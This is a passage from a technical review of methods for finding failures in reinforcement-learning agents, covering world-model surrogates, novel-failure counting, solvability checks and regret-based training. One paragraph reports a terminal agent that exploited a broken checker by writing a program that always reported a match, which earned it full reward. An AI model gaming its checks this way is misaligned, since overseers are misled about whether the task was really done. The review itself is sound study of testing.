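Without imagined episodes, the DonkeyCar score fell by more than half, while the Humanoid score hardly changed. Xu and colleagues suggest that a humanoid's starting pose and velocities largely determine whether it stays up, so imagined episodes add little. By contrast, whether a car stays on the road depends on how it leaves one bend and enters the next.

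In Parking, more than half of the gain over the older surrogates remained without imagination, so that part must have come from something else, most likely training on the step-by-step records. In DonkeyCar, the version without imagination did worse than an ordinary polynomial, which suggests that the simple classifier was poor. The gap between 0.263 and 0.393 is therefore a fairer estimate of what DreamTest adds there than the gap between 0.177 and 0.393.

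Xu and colleagues also cut the imagined episodes short and found that the rankings got worse. They conclude that predictions become more informative as the model imagines more of the episode. But in Humanoid, stopping halfway scored 0.115, far below the 0.205 of the version that imagined nothing. Missing information can't explain that gap, since the halfway version had more information. A likelier cause is that stopping early applies the failure prediction to the middle of an episode, when the model had learned it only from endings.

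### Other world models and their blind spots

Video world models can generate imagined episodes for robots whose policies have no log of early failures. The video model in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* correctly ranked eight versions of a robot policy by their success in ordinary scenes. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked in *WorldFailBench* whether such models also simulate failures accurately.

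One study used 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a small change, such as moving or turning an object, sharply reduced a policy's success in a conventional simulator. It ran the same policy on both scenes inside seven robot world models. In 400 of the 420 comparisons, the world model understated the drop in success. In one pair, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut the policy's success rate in the simulator from 100% to 0%. Four of the world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

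The model that best tracked the success rates of five policies barely tracked the stage of the task at which they failed. Its average correlation with the conventional simulator was 0.60 for success rates and 0.05 for the stage of failure. Rerunning the conventional simulator gave correlations of 0.94 and 0.90, respectively, so chance explains little of the gap.

A model that reduces the differences between neighbouring configurations may leave hill climbing with no slope to follow. DreamTest, which Zhang and colleagues did not test, has a related fault. Its imagined DonkeyCar sometimes keeps driving past the point where the real one crashed, which pushes the failure scores towards zero. Xu and colleagues point out that the order of the scores can still stay the same.

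A world model can also miss a failure because it generates too few episodes. If the contents of an open bag would spill in one of every 50 imagined futures, ten samples have an 82% chance of showing no spill. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for bad futures instead of relying on random sampling. Its video models start from random noise, and once the robot's movements are fixed, the noise determines the whole video. A second model, which can answer questions about video, checks whether the feared event happens, and the search adjusts the noise to make a "yes" more likely. A penalty keeps the noise statistically ordinary, because unusual noise can produce videos of impossible events.

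Seo and colleagues' method raised the share of serious outcomes detected from 54% to 94% on world models for driving and robot arms. In the notation of Uesato and colleagues, it searches over the chance events Z while the configuration x stays fixed. It can show that a spill is possible according to the model, but not how often one would happen.

### Labels that go out of date

An agent may fail on a configuration halfway through training but handle it easily once training is finished. Biagiola and Tonella warned about this in 2023, and added that random exploratory actions may have caused some of the failures logged during training. They still used the logged outcomes to measure their classifiers' accuracy. Xu and colleagues reran the configurations with the finished agents to see how many outcomes changed.

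| Task | Configurations rerun | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures | Failure rate in the log | Failure rate when rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| DonkeyCar | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | 11.5% | 12.8% |

In Parking, about 60% of the recorded failures no longer occurred. The old evaluation would still have given a surrogate credit for ranking the configurations that had produced them as dangerous.

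The changes in Humanoid and DonkeyCar may instead be noise, because both simulators are non-deterministic and Xu and colleagues ran each configuration only once. If an agent fails on a configuration in 30% of runs, two runs will disagree 42% of the time, and the disagreements will split evenly between the two directions. In Humanoid, the numbers of changes in each direction are nearly equal, which is consistent with noise. Running the finished agent twice on the same configurations would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

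DreamTest ranked first among the surrogates in all three tasks with both the original and the corrected labels. Its Parking score fell from 0.156 to 0.120 after the correction, but there were also fewer failures to find. The score was 6 times that of a random ranking before the correction and nearly 9 times after it.

### Counting only novel failures

When Indago's hill climbing starts from an old failure, it keeps that seed among its candidates and returns it if no altered copy gets a higher prediction. The tester then reruns a configuration already in the log, and if the agent fails again, the old counting method includes the repeat as a new failure.

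Xu and colleagues therefore counted only novel failures. They gave every method 50 runs of the agent and repeated each experiment ten times. They combined the surrogates with three of the searches used to evaluate Indago. Two of these, hill climbing and a genetic algorithm, start from logged failures. The third, ranking, scores 3,000 new random configurations and runs the best. They also tested ensembles, which average the scores of ten separately trained models.

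The table shows the average number of novel failures per 50 runs. For surrogates, it gives the result with whichever search worked best.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest, ten models | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best rival surrogate, ten models | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| DreamTest, one model | 10.2 | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| Best rival surrogate, one model | 5.4 | 11.7 | 6.3 |
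| Indago-Nexus | 5.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Best of random testing and MDPFuzz | 0.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Replaying old failures | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With ten models, DreamTest's lead is statistically significant in Parking and DonkeyCar but not in Humanoid. Replay scores zero by definition, although in the 2023 study it found more Parking failures than any version of Indago.

A tester does not know in advance which search will work best. In Parking, DreamTest found 14.5 failures with hill climbing but only 6.6 with ranking, fewer than the best competing method found. In DonkeyCar, ranking did better, finding 12.2 failures to hill climbing's 4.7. Hill climbing also took 30 to 40 hours there because it kept producing invalid tracks, while ranking took less than half an hour.

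The low figures for MDPFuzz are weak evidence about fuzzing in general, because MDPFuzz normally builds up its pool over thousands of runs. With only 50, it can do little better than random testing.

The DonkeyCar figure for random testing seems too low. If 12.8% of the logged tracks make the finished agent fail, 50 random tracks should produce about six failures, yet random testing found fewer than one. Xu and colleagues do not explain the difference. The random tracks may have been easier than the logged ones, perhaps because they came from a different version of the generator. The comparison between surrogates is less affected, since they all ranked tracks from the same generator.

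#### Runs saved and time saved

A DonkeyCar world model takes about an hour to train, so training ten one after another takes about ten hours. At 0.7 failures per 50 runs, random testing or MDPFuzz would need about 870 runs to match the 12.2 failures that DreamTest found in 50. If each run lasts 30 seconds, those 870 runs would take a little over seven hours. On these assumptions, DreamTest is slower for the first batch of failures but becomes faster from the second batch on, because the tester can reuse the trained models. On a physical robot, where someone has to supervise each run, DreamTest's advantage would come much sooner.

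#### What counts as novel

A failure counts as novel if its configuration differs from every recorded failure in at least one number after rounding to four decimal places. In Parking, turning the car by 0.036 degrees (0.0001 of a full turn) is enough. The measure also does not compare the 50 tests with one another, so ten near-copies of one new crash count as ten novel failures.

To check for this, Xu and colleagues grouped the failing episodes by the agent's behaviour and counted how many groups each method covered. The count depends on how finely the episodes are divided, so they repeated it with every number of groups from 2 to 40. With ranking, DreamTest covered the most groups at nearly every setting in Parking and Humanoid. In DonkeyCar, it led when the episodes were divided into many groups, but some other methods covered more when there were only a few.

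Part of this lead comes from finding more failures, since 20 failures can fall into more groups than 10. The grouping also compares episodes step by step, so the same kind of crash early and late on a track may end up in different groups. Bartlett and colleagues had counted distinct failures similarly but without removing replays, so their count could include old failures.

### A search that returns to old failures

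The recount made the biggest difference when Xu and colleagues combined DreamTest with the genetic algorithm in DonkeyCar. On average, 36.8 of the 50 tests ended in failure, but 33.0 of those were exact replays of failures in the log. Only 3.8 were novel, and they covered 1.1 behavioural groups. Ranking with the same models found 12.2 novel failures in 4.8 groups. The old method of counting would have made the genetic algorithm look about three times as good as ranking, even though the algorithm found less than a third as many novel failures.

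Xu and colleagues suggest that DreamTest is too accurate for this search because it identifies the dangerous region around a known crash so precisely that the search never leaves, while a less accurate surrogate's noisier scores let it move elsewhere. Results from the other five surrogates, all less accurate than DreamTest, only partly support this. With the same search, the neural-network classifier found 5.5 novel failures and the regressor 6.7, but the other three found between 0.9 and 1.6.

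Staying in a dangerous region also does not explain why the replays were exact. A search that kept making small changes around a crash would return near-copies, which count as novel, but this search must have returned the old tracks unaltered. DreamTest may have trained on many of these failures and scored them higher than any altered copy, or many altered tracks may have been invalid, as they were for hill climbing. A tester could distinguish between these explanations by starting the search only from failures that the model did not see during training.

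In 2023, Indago's genetic algorithm also started from logged failures, and it found 42 failures per 100 DonkeyCar tracks. Biagiola and Tonella counted every failure, so some of the 42 may have been replays of logged ones. The wide variety among the failing tracks does not rule this out, because replaying many different logged failures would also produce varied tracks.

The simplest remedy is to forbid the search from returning a configuration already in the log. That would stop exact replays, but the search could still return a track that differs from a logged one only in the fourth decimal place. A stronger remedy is to reward distance from known failures, much as Indago-Nexus rewards distance from its own earlier selections. Xu and colleagues list a search that takes novelty into account as future work.

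### Agents that fail often

The finished agents in these experiments failed on 1.4% to 12.8% of the logged configurations. DreamTest found its first failure after a median of 1.5 to 12.5 runs, depending on the task and search. The 2018 humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so good results on the newer benchmarks do not show that DreamTest could find a failure that rare.

Ranking 3,000 random configurations would usually be useless for that humanoid, because the pool would have less than a 3% chance of containing even one that causes a fall. The tester could draw a larger pool, since an ensemble of ten DreamTest models scores a configuration in about 10 milliseconds and could score 110,000 in about 18 minutes.

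The quality of the ranking would be a bigger obstacle. If DreamTest ranked failures only as well as it does in Parking, the one fall in a pool of 110,000 would on average have about 20,000 harmless configurations above it. A test of the top 50 would find the fall only if DreamTest ranked it far better than the average failure. The 2018 predictor ranked at least one kind of fall that well for each humanoid agent. The 2026 experiments don't show whether imagining the episode would make such a search better or worse.

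## Whether the agent is at fault, and whether retraining removes the failure

If a tester puts a parked car in the target spot of the Parking task, every agent will fail, so the failure is no evidence against any of them. Yet a search for failures favours impossible configurations like this one, because their failure probability is 1.

As agents improve, impossible configurations account for a larger share of their failures. Suppose that one random configuration in 1,000 is impossible and that the agent fails on one in 100 of the others. Impossible configurations then cause about one failure in eleven. If further training reduces the agent's failure rate on the other configurations to one in 10,000, impossible ones cause about ten failures in eleven.

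### Constraints, other agents and more training

Designers can try to exclude impossible configurations in advance, as Biagiola and Tonella do with their validity constraints. This takes no extra runs, but it only excludes the kinds of impossibility the designer thought of. In Parking, an agent also fails if it runs out of time, and no constraint guarantees that a perfect driver could finish in time from every start. In Humanoid, the limits on the starting values do not guarantee that a robot could stay upright from every combination.

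A more direct way to check that a failing start is solvable is to find another agent that succeeds from it. Lin and colleagues published an "oracle agent" for each of the three tasks whose starting ranges they had changed, so anyone can run this check. They also checked that the most difficult starts in each task were solvable, and concluded that every failure must be the agent's fault.

If an oracle agent succeeds from a start where the tested agent fails, that start is solvable. The check on the most difficult starts is weaker because it assumes the tester knows which starts those are, and Lin and colleagues guessed slightly wrong for Mountain Car. Humanoid has no oracle agent, and it has too many supposedly hardest starts for anyone to try more than a tiny sample.

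If the oracle agent fails too, the tester can't tell from that alone whether the configuration is impossible or the two agents share a weakness, as the maze agents and Go programs did.

The tester can also continue training the agent on the failing configuration. If the agent learns to succeed, the configuration was solvable, as Goel and colleagues showed with their altered plug. This is especially good evidence because the retrained agent has the same observations and actions as the original. If the agent keeps failing, the configuration may be impossible or the extra training may have been too short.

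In *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems*, Biagiola and Tonella (2022) resumed training in this way with their tool AlphaTest, although their aim was to measure how well agents adapt. AlphaTest looks for pairs of similar configurations where the agent learns to handle one but not the other. Their later tool, Indago, keeps the agent fixed during the search.

### A planner that attempts the same task

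Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, used a search program instead of a second learned agent. Their tool, AIProbe, works in three stages:

1. Generate 10,000 tasks. For each setting, the tool divides the range into equal intervals and draws values from every interval, so the tasks cover the whole range evenly.
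2. Give each task to a planner that can take the same actions as the agent but does not use the agent's policy or its model of the environment.
3. Run the agent on the tasks that the planner solved. If the agent fails one of these, the agent is at fault. If the planner found no solution to a task, the environment is at fault.

The planner tries random sequences of actions in the simulator. It sets their length by the distance to the goal, measured in hundredths of each setting's range. From square (32, 23) to square (13, 2) of a 32×32 grid, the distance is 59 hundredths in one direction and 65 in the other, so the planner tries sequences of 124 actions. It then measures the distance again from where a sequence ended and continues, stepping back whenever it reaches a crash. If it finds no way to reach the goal, a breadth-first search, which tries shorter sequences before longer ones, checks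 whether the task is impossible.

The table shows the average results over ten repetitions for the original, unmodified agents.

| Task | Tasks the planner solved | Tasks judged impossible | Solvable tasks the agent failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 9,975 | 25 | 263 |
| Coop Navi (three agents reaching landmarks) | 9,939 | 48 | 98 |
| Flappy Bird (flying through gaps between pipes) | 1,375 | 933 | 268 |
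| Lava (crossing a grid with deadly squares) | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 |

All 6,815 of the Lava agent's failures were on grids with no safe route. This agent plans its route with a model of the grid and was not trained by reinforcement learning. The generator causes most of these failures because it picks the number of lava squares at random, with every number from zero to the whole grid equally likely. In a large random grid, there is usually no route from one side to the other once about 41% of the squares are blocked.

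In Coop Navi, about a third of the failures were on tasks judged impossible. In ACAS Xu, the share was below a tenth, but this figure is uncertain because the paper also gives totals of 54 and 483 failures for the same agent, and neither matches the table.

Mehta and colleagues also tested agents with deliberate flaws. When the Coop Navi agents could no longer observe each other's positions, they failed about 4,690 solvable tasks instead of 98, so AIProbe detects a serious flaw. In ACAS Xu, however, the flawed agents failed less often than the original because they flew faster and avoided some collisions.

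#### What the planner gets wrong

In Flappy Bird, the planner ran out of time on about 7,700 of the 10,000 tasks, even with an hour and a half for each. The agent's failure on one of those tasks could be the fault of the agent or the environment.

Some of the tasks labeled impossible may be solvable. Mehta and colleagues compared AIProbe's planner with breadth-first search alone, giving each 30 minutes per task. In Lava, which has a finite grid, both methods found 6,938 impossible tasks. In Coop Navi, where positions are continuous, AIProbe's planner labeled 34 tasks impossible, while breadth-first search proved none impossible and ran out of time on 128.

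The planner also needs a simulator that always responds to the same actions in the same way. Bipedal Walker's physics engine does not, so AIProbe could not determine which of the roughly 7,880 failures in 10,000 tasks were the agent's fault. Some of the terrain may have been impassable, but nobody knows how much.

A planner can also make an agent look worse than it is. The Flappy Bird agent observes only the next two pairs of pipes. If the bird can reach the third gap only by climbing early, the planner can find the right moves by trying them in the simulator, while the agent would have to guess. The planner's success shows that some sequence of actions works, but not that the agent had enough information to choose it.

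### Comparison with an easier version

Another check needs neither a planner nor a second agent. *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin and colleagues, 2025) builds on π-fuzz, a framework by Eniser and other colleagues (2022). In the 2025 paper, configuration s′ relaxes configuration s if every solution to s also works for s′.

Removing a wall from a maze leaves every old route open. If the agent solves the original maze but fails once the wall is gone, the agent is at fault, because its earlier route would still have reached the goal. Bhatt and colleagues' maze agent handled a cluttered maze but got stuck in one with few walls, so testing it before and after removing walls might well have exposed this weakness.

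If the agent fails both versions, the comparison doesn't show whether the agent is at fault. It can therefore miss a large region of solvable configurations where the agent always fails. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing reinforcement learning policies, notes that satisfying such relations is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. For example, an agent that fails every maze satisfies the relation.

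The tester must also be right about which version is easier. Starting a pole at a smaller angle does not relax the original balancing task in the strict sense, even though it looks easier, because the pushes that save a pole leaning three degrees could knock over one leaning one degree.

### When the outcome depends on chance

In a simulator with randomness, a single run can mislead a tester, whether it ends in success or failure. An oracle agent that succeeds once shows that success is possible, but perhaps no policy could succeed in more than a third of runs. Before blaming an agent for failing most of the time, testers should therefore check that another policy succeeds most of the time in the same configuration.

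Biagiola and Tonella run the agent ten times on each configuration and count a failure only if more than half of the runs fail. This reduces the chance that bad luck is counted as a failure, but it misses many real failures. An agent that fails on a configuration in 30% of runs would pass about 95% of the time. Uesato and colleagues used a failure predictor to choose stances from which a humanoid fell in about 3% of runs. If each stance had a 3% risk, Biagiola and Tonella's rule would report a failure about once in 7 million tests of ten runs each. For rare failures, it makes more sense to estimate the agent's failure probability on each configuration and compare it with that of the best available policy.

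Eniser and colleagues (2025) run the agent N times on a harder configuration and N times on an easier one, pair the runs, and report a bug only if the agent earns less on the easier configuration in every pair. If the agent does equally well on both and no rewards are tied, this happens by chance with probability 1/2ᴺ. Testing 1,000 such pairs of configurations would produce about 31 false alarms with N = 5 and about one with N = 10. The rule also misses real bugs: if the agent earns less on the easier configuration in 90% of paired runs, a test with N = 10 would detect the bug only 35% of the time.

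### How often the environment is broken

All these checks rely on the task working as intended, which is risky when software generates the tasks. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 500 websites that a language model had created for training agents on tasks such as shopping and banking. For each task, they looked for a sequence of actions, up to a length limit, that completed it.

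Fewer than half of the tasks had a defect. Some links were broken, some pages contradicted each other, and some tasks needed a button or a step that did not exist. Missing buttons and steps were less common than other defects but the most likely to make a task impossible. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues used fixed rules and language models to find and repair these defects.

| Measure | As generated | After fixed rules only | After full checking and repair |
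|---|---|---|---|
| Defects per website | 12.4 | 9.8 | 3.3 |
| Task-blocking defects per website | 4.9 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| Tasks with a working solution | 48.6% | 53.2% | 94.8% |
| Success rate of human testers | 36.9% | 27.2% | 91.4% |

On the original websites, even a perfect agent would have failed about half of the tasks. Human testers' low success rate supports this, since people should be able to complete most ordinary shopping and banking tasks.

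The repaired websites are good enough for training. An agent trained on them by reinforcement learning succeeded on 58.7% of tasks on new websites, compared with 38.5% when the researchers left out the check for missing steps. But they would be a poor test for rare failures. About 5.2% of their tasks have no known solution, so if an agent failed only one solvable task in 1,000, about 50 of its failures would come from these tasks for every one that was its own fault.

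A fault in the environment can also make a failure look like a success. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to replace a program that compares software version numbers. The original was broken and reported a match for everything, and the automatic checker only tested whether the replacement agreed with the original. The agent noticed the bug, wrote a program that always reported a match, and received full reward. A search for failures would never flag this episode, so testers need to inspect some successes too.

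### Retraining on the failures

Once a tester has shown that the agent is at fault, the developer can train it on the failing configurations. The easiest test of the retrained agent is to rerun those configurations, which it could pass by memorising them. A better test uses similar configurations that it did not train on. The hardest test is to search again for configurations that make the retrained agent fail. For example, the Go program KataGo learned to beat its earlier attackers but then lost to new ones.

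Retraining can also break something that used to work, so AlphaTest tests each adapted agent for regressions as well as new abilities. Because the retrained agent is a new policy, a tester has to rerun the cases the old agent passed as well as those it failed. Xu and colleagues reran the outcomes in their training logs for the same reason.

#### Bug states as starting states

Eniser and colleagues tried adding failures during training in six 2D games, including two simplified driving tasks. They first generated a pool of 500 or 1,000 pairs of states, one harder than the other. At regular intervals, they tested the agent on the whole pool and saved every easier state in which it scored lower than in the paired harder state. They called these bug states, although the agent may have scored lower in some without failing.

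Later episodes started from either an ordinary state or a saved bug state. The probability of choosing a bug state was

p\* = α(1 − Δ),

where Δ is the average change in reward from one episode to the next, as a fraction of the highest reward. They set α to 0.5 in five games and 0.35 in the sixth. If rewards changed by 10% on average, the agent would start from a bug state 45% of the time. When rewards fluctuated more, it saw fewer bug states, which gave it more practice at the ordinary task.

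They trained five agents in each game with this method and five without it, then compared agents that earned similar rewards. Bug states were clearly less common with the method in Lunar Lander and the Highway driving game, and slightly less common in two Minigrid tasks. The results for Bipedal Walker and the Intersection driving game were mixed. At one reward level in Intersection, the agents trained on bug states had more bugs than the others.

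The researchers suggest that on hard tasks an agent may forget how to handle ordinary starts while it practises on bug states, and then forget the bug states when it returns to ordinary ones. If there are few bug states, it may overfit to them.

Eniser and colleagues counted the remaining bugs in the same pool that had supplied the training states, so their results show whether training fixed the cases already found. They did not test the agents on a new pool, so some of the improvement could come from memorisation.

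#### Finding a weakness and generating more examples

In October 2026, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Failures to Learnable Worlds*, trained agents on a general weakness instead of on individual failures. Their agents search simulated houses for an object, such as a mug. The method, WEDGE, works as follows:

1. Run the agent on a set of episodes and record measurements such as the number of rooms and the length of the shortest route to the target.
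2. Show a language model 15 successes and 15 failures, and ask it to propose a feature that might explain the difference, written as a short program.
3. Compute that feature for every episode in the set, and keep it if success rates differ enough between the third of episodes with the highest values and the third with the lowest.
4. Choose the feature with the largest difference, then move the target, change the start or generate a new house to produce more episodes in the range where the agent does badly.
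5. Run the agent five times on each new episode and keep only those with two or three successes.
6. Train the agent on the episodes that remain.

For two of the three agents, the strongest feature was the share of the shortest route the agent has to travel before the target comes into view. Success rates differed by about 37 percentage points between low and high values. For the third agent, DD-PPO, it was how visible the target was, with a difference of 28.5 points.

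DD-PPO continued its reinforcement learning on the new episodes, and Uni-NaVid learned to imitate its own successful runs on them. The researchers could not change the weights of Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model, so they put one successful run in its prompt as a worked example. The table compares WEDGE with the same amount of training on random episodes and on episodes chosen only because the agent had often failed them.

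| Agent | Before | Random episodes | Difficult episodes | WEDGE, one round | WEDGE, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-PPO | 82.1% | 82.3% | 82.4% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| Uni-NaVid | 51.6% | 46.6% | 53.1% | 54.5% | 55.7% |
| Gemini | 41.0% | 40.7% | 41.8% | 43.7% | 44.3% |

Training DD-PPO on the episodes where it failed most often barely helped. Some of those episodes may have been impossible or too hard to learn from. WEDGE's requirement of at least two successes excludes impossible episodes. DD-PPO's success rate rose to 85.4% after training on only the 668 episodes that passed this filter, compared with 84.4% after training on all 4,215 episodes that matched its weakness.

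The gains are modest, and those for Gemini could be due to chance because its test had only 300 episodes. The evidence for Uni-NaVid is stronger because its success rate also rose from 69.2% to 73.4% on HM3D, a separate set of houses scanned from real buildings. Training on difficult episodes did not improve its result there.

These tests measured performance on other episodes of the same task, and the gains were largest where the agents had been weak. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also repeated the diagnosis after training, in effect a limited new search. DD-PPO and Uni-NaVid still had the same main weakness, while Gemini's had changed to finding targets in remote rooms. Retraining therefore reduced the kinds of failure that WEDGE had identified but did not eliminate them.

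WEDGE's filter would work badly for rare failures. If an agent succeeds in 99% of runs on some episode, the chance that it succeeds in two or three of five runs is about 1 in 1,000. A developer who wanted to train on such episodes would need many more runs of each.

### Training on the largest regret

Regret-based environment design looks for configurations that are difficult for the agent but still solvable, without a separate solvability check. It uses the same idea of regret as MADRID, the search that Samvelyan and colleagues ran on simulated football. For policy π and configuration x,

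regret(π, x) = max over π′ of V(π′, x) − V(π, x),

where V is the average total reward and π′ can be any policy. Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching the goal of a maze and 0 otherwise. If it fails a solvable maze, its regret is 1 − 0 = 1. If the maze is impossible, even the best policy earns 0, so the regret is 0 − 0 = 0. A search for low reward would treat the two mazes as equally good finds, but a search for high regret would choose only the solvable one.

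MADRID estimated the best achievable reward from existing reference policies. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes two other ways to estimate it. One, from an earlier method called PAIRED, is to train a second agent and use its reward as the estimate. The other is to use the highest reward the original agent has ever earned on that configuration.

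Both can give a solvable configuration the same score as an impossible one. If neither agent has ever reached the goal, the estimated regret is zero even if a route exists. The choice of second agent can also distort the search. In a car-racing task, PAIRED often generated simple tracks that happened to suit the second agent.

#### Why ordinary training tolerates rare failures

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn the wrong goal because it usually leads to the right behaviour. In one task, a mouse has to find cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner of a maze. A mouse that always goes to the corner does well in training but fails when the cheese is elsewhere.

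Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in a fraction α of the training mazes and total reward in each maze is between 0 and 1. The corner-seeking mouse loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the rest, so its average reward is within α of the best possible. If training stops when the agent is within ε of the best average, and α is no larger than ε, it may produce this mouse. Similarly, a humanoid that falls once in 110,000 episodes is within 1/110,000 of a perfect success rate, so eliminating the falls would barely raise the average success it is trained to maximize.

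Minimax regret training instead tries to minimize the agent's worst regret. When the agent can observe the whole maze, the ideal policy has zero regret in every maze. If training brings the worst regret within ε of zero, the agent's regret is at most ε in any maze, solvable or not, however rare that maze was in training. Its average regret is therefore also at most ε, even if the mix of mazes changes after training.

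#### What happened in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid-world tasks. They varied the share of informative training mazes, such as those with cheese away from the corner, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They compared ordinary training on random mazes with methods that trained on the mazes with the highest estimated regret. The most flexible of these methods, ACCEL, also created new mazes by altering existing ones.

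In the cheese-in-the-corner task, agents given ordinary training learned the wrong goal until about 10% of the mazes were informative. Agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the right goal when 1% were informative, and with some methods even fewer were enough. When a graph algorithm supplied the exact best reward for each maze, ACCEL remained robust in all three tasks, even with one informative maze in 100,000.

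In a task where a mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests, ACCEL did much worse when it had to estimate the best reward from the agent's past results, and ordinary training outperformed it. A high reward was hard to achieve by chance in the informative mazes, so ACCEL underestimated the regret there and trained on the wrong mazes.

These tests used newly generated informative mazes, so they measured whether the agents could handle similar cases. The researchers also moved the cheese to 122 positions in a single maze. Agents trained with the more advanced methods handled more of those positions, though not always all of them. This systematic sweep was not designed to search for the agent's worst failures.

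Bhatt and colleagues' search provides a harder test, because the agent that got stuck in their solvable mazes had trained with ACCEL.
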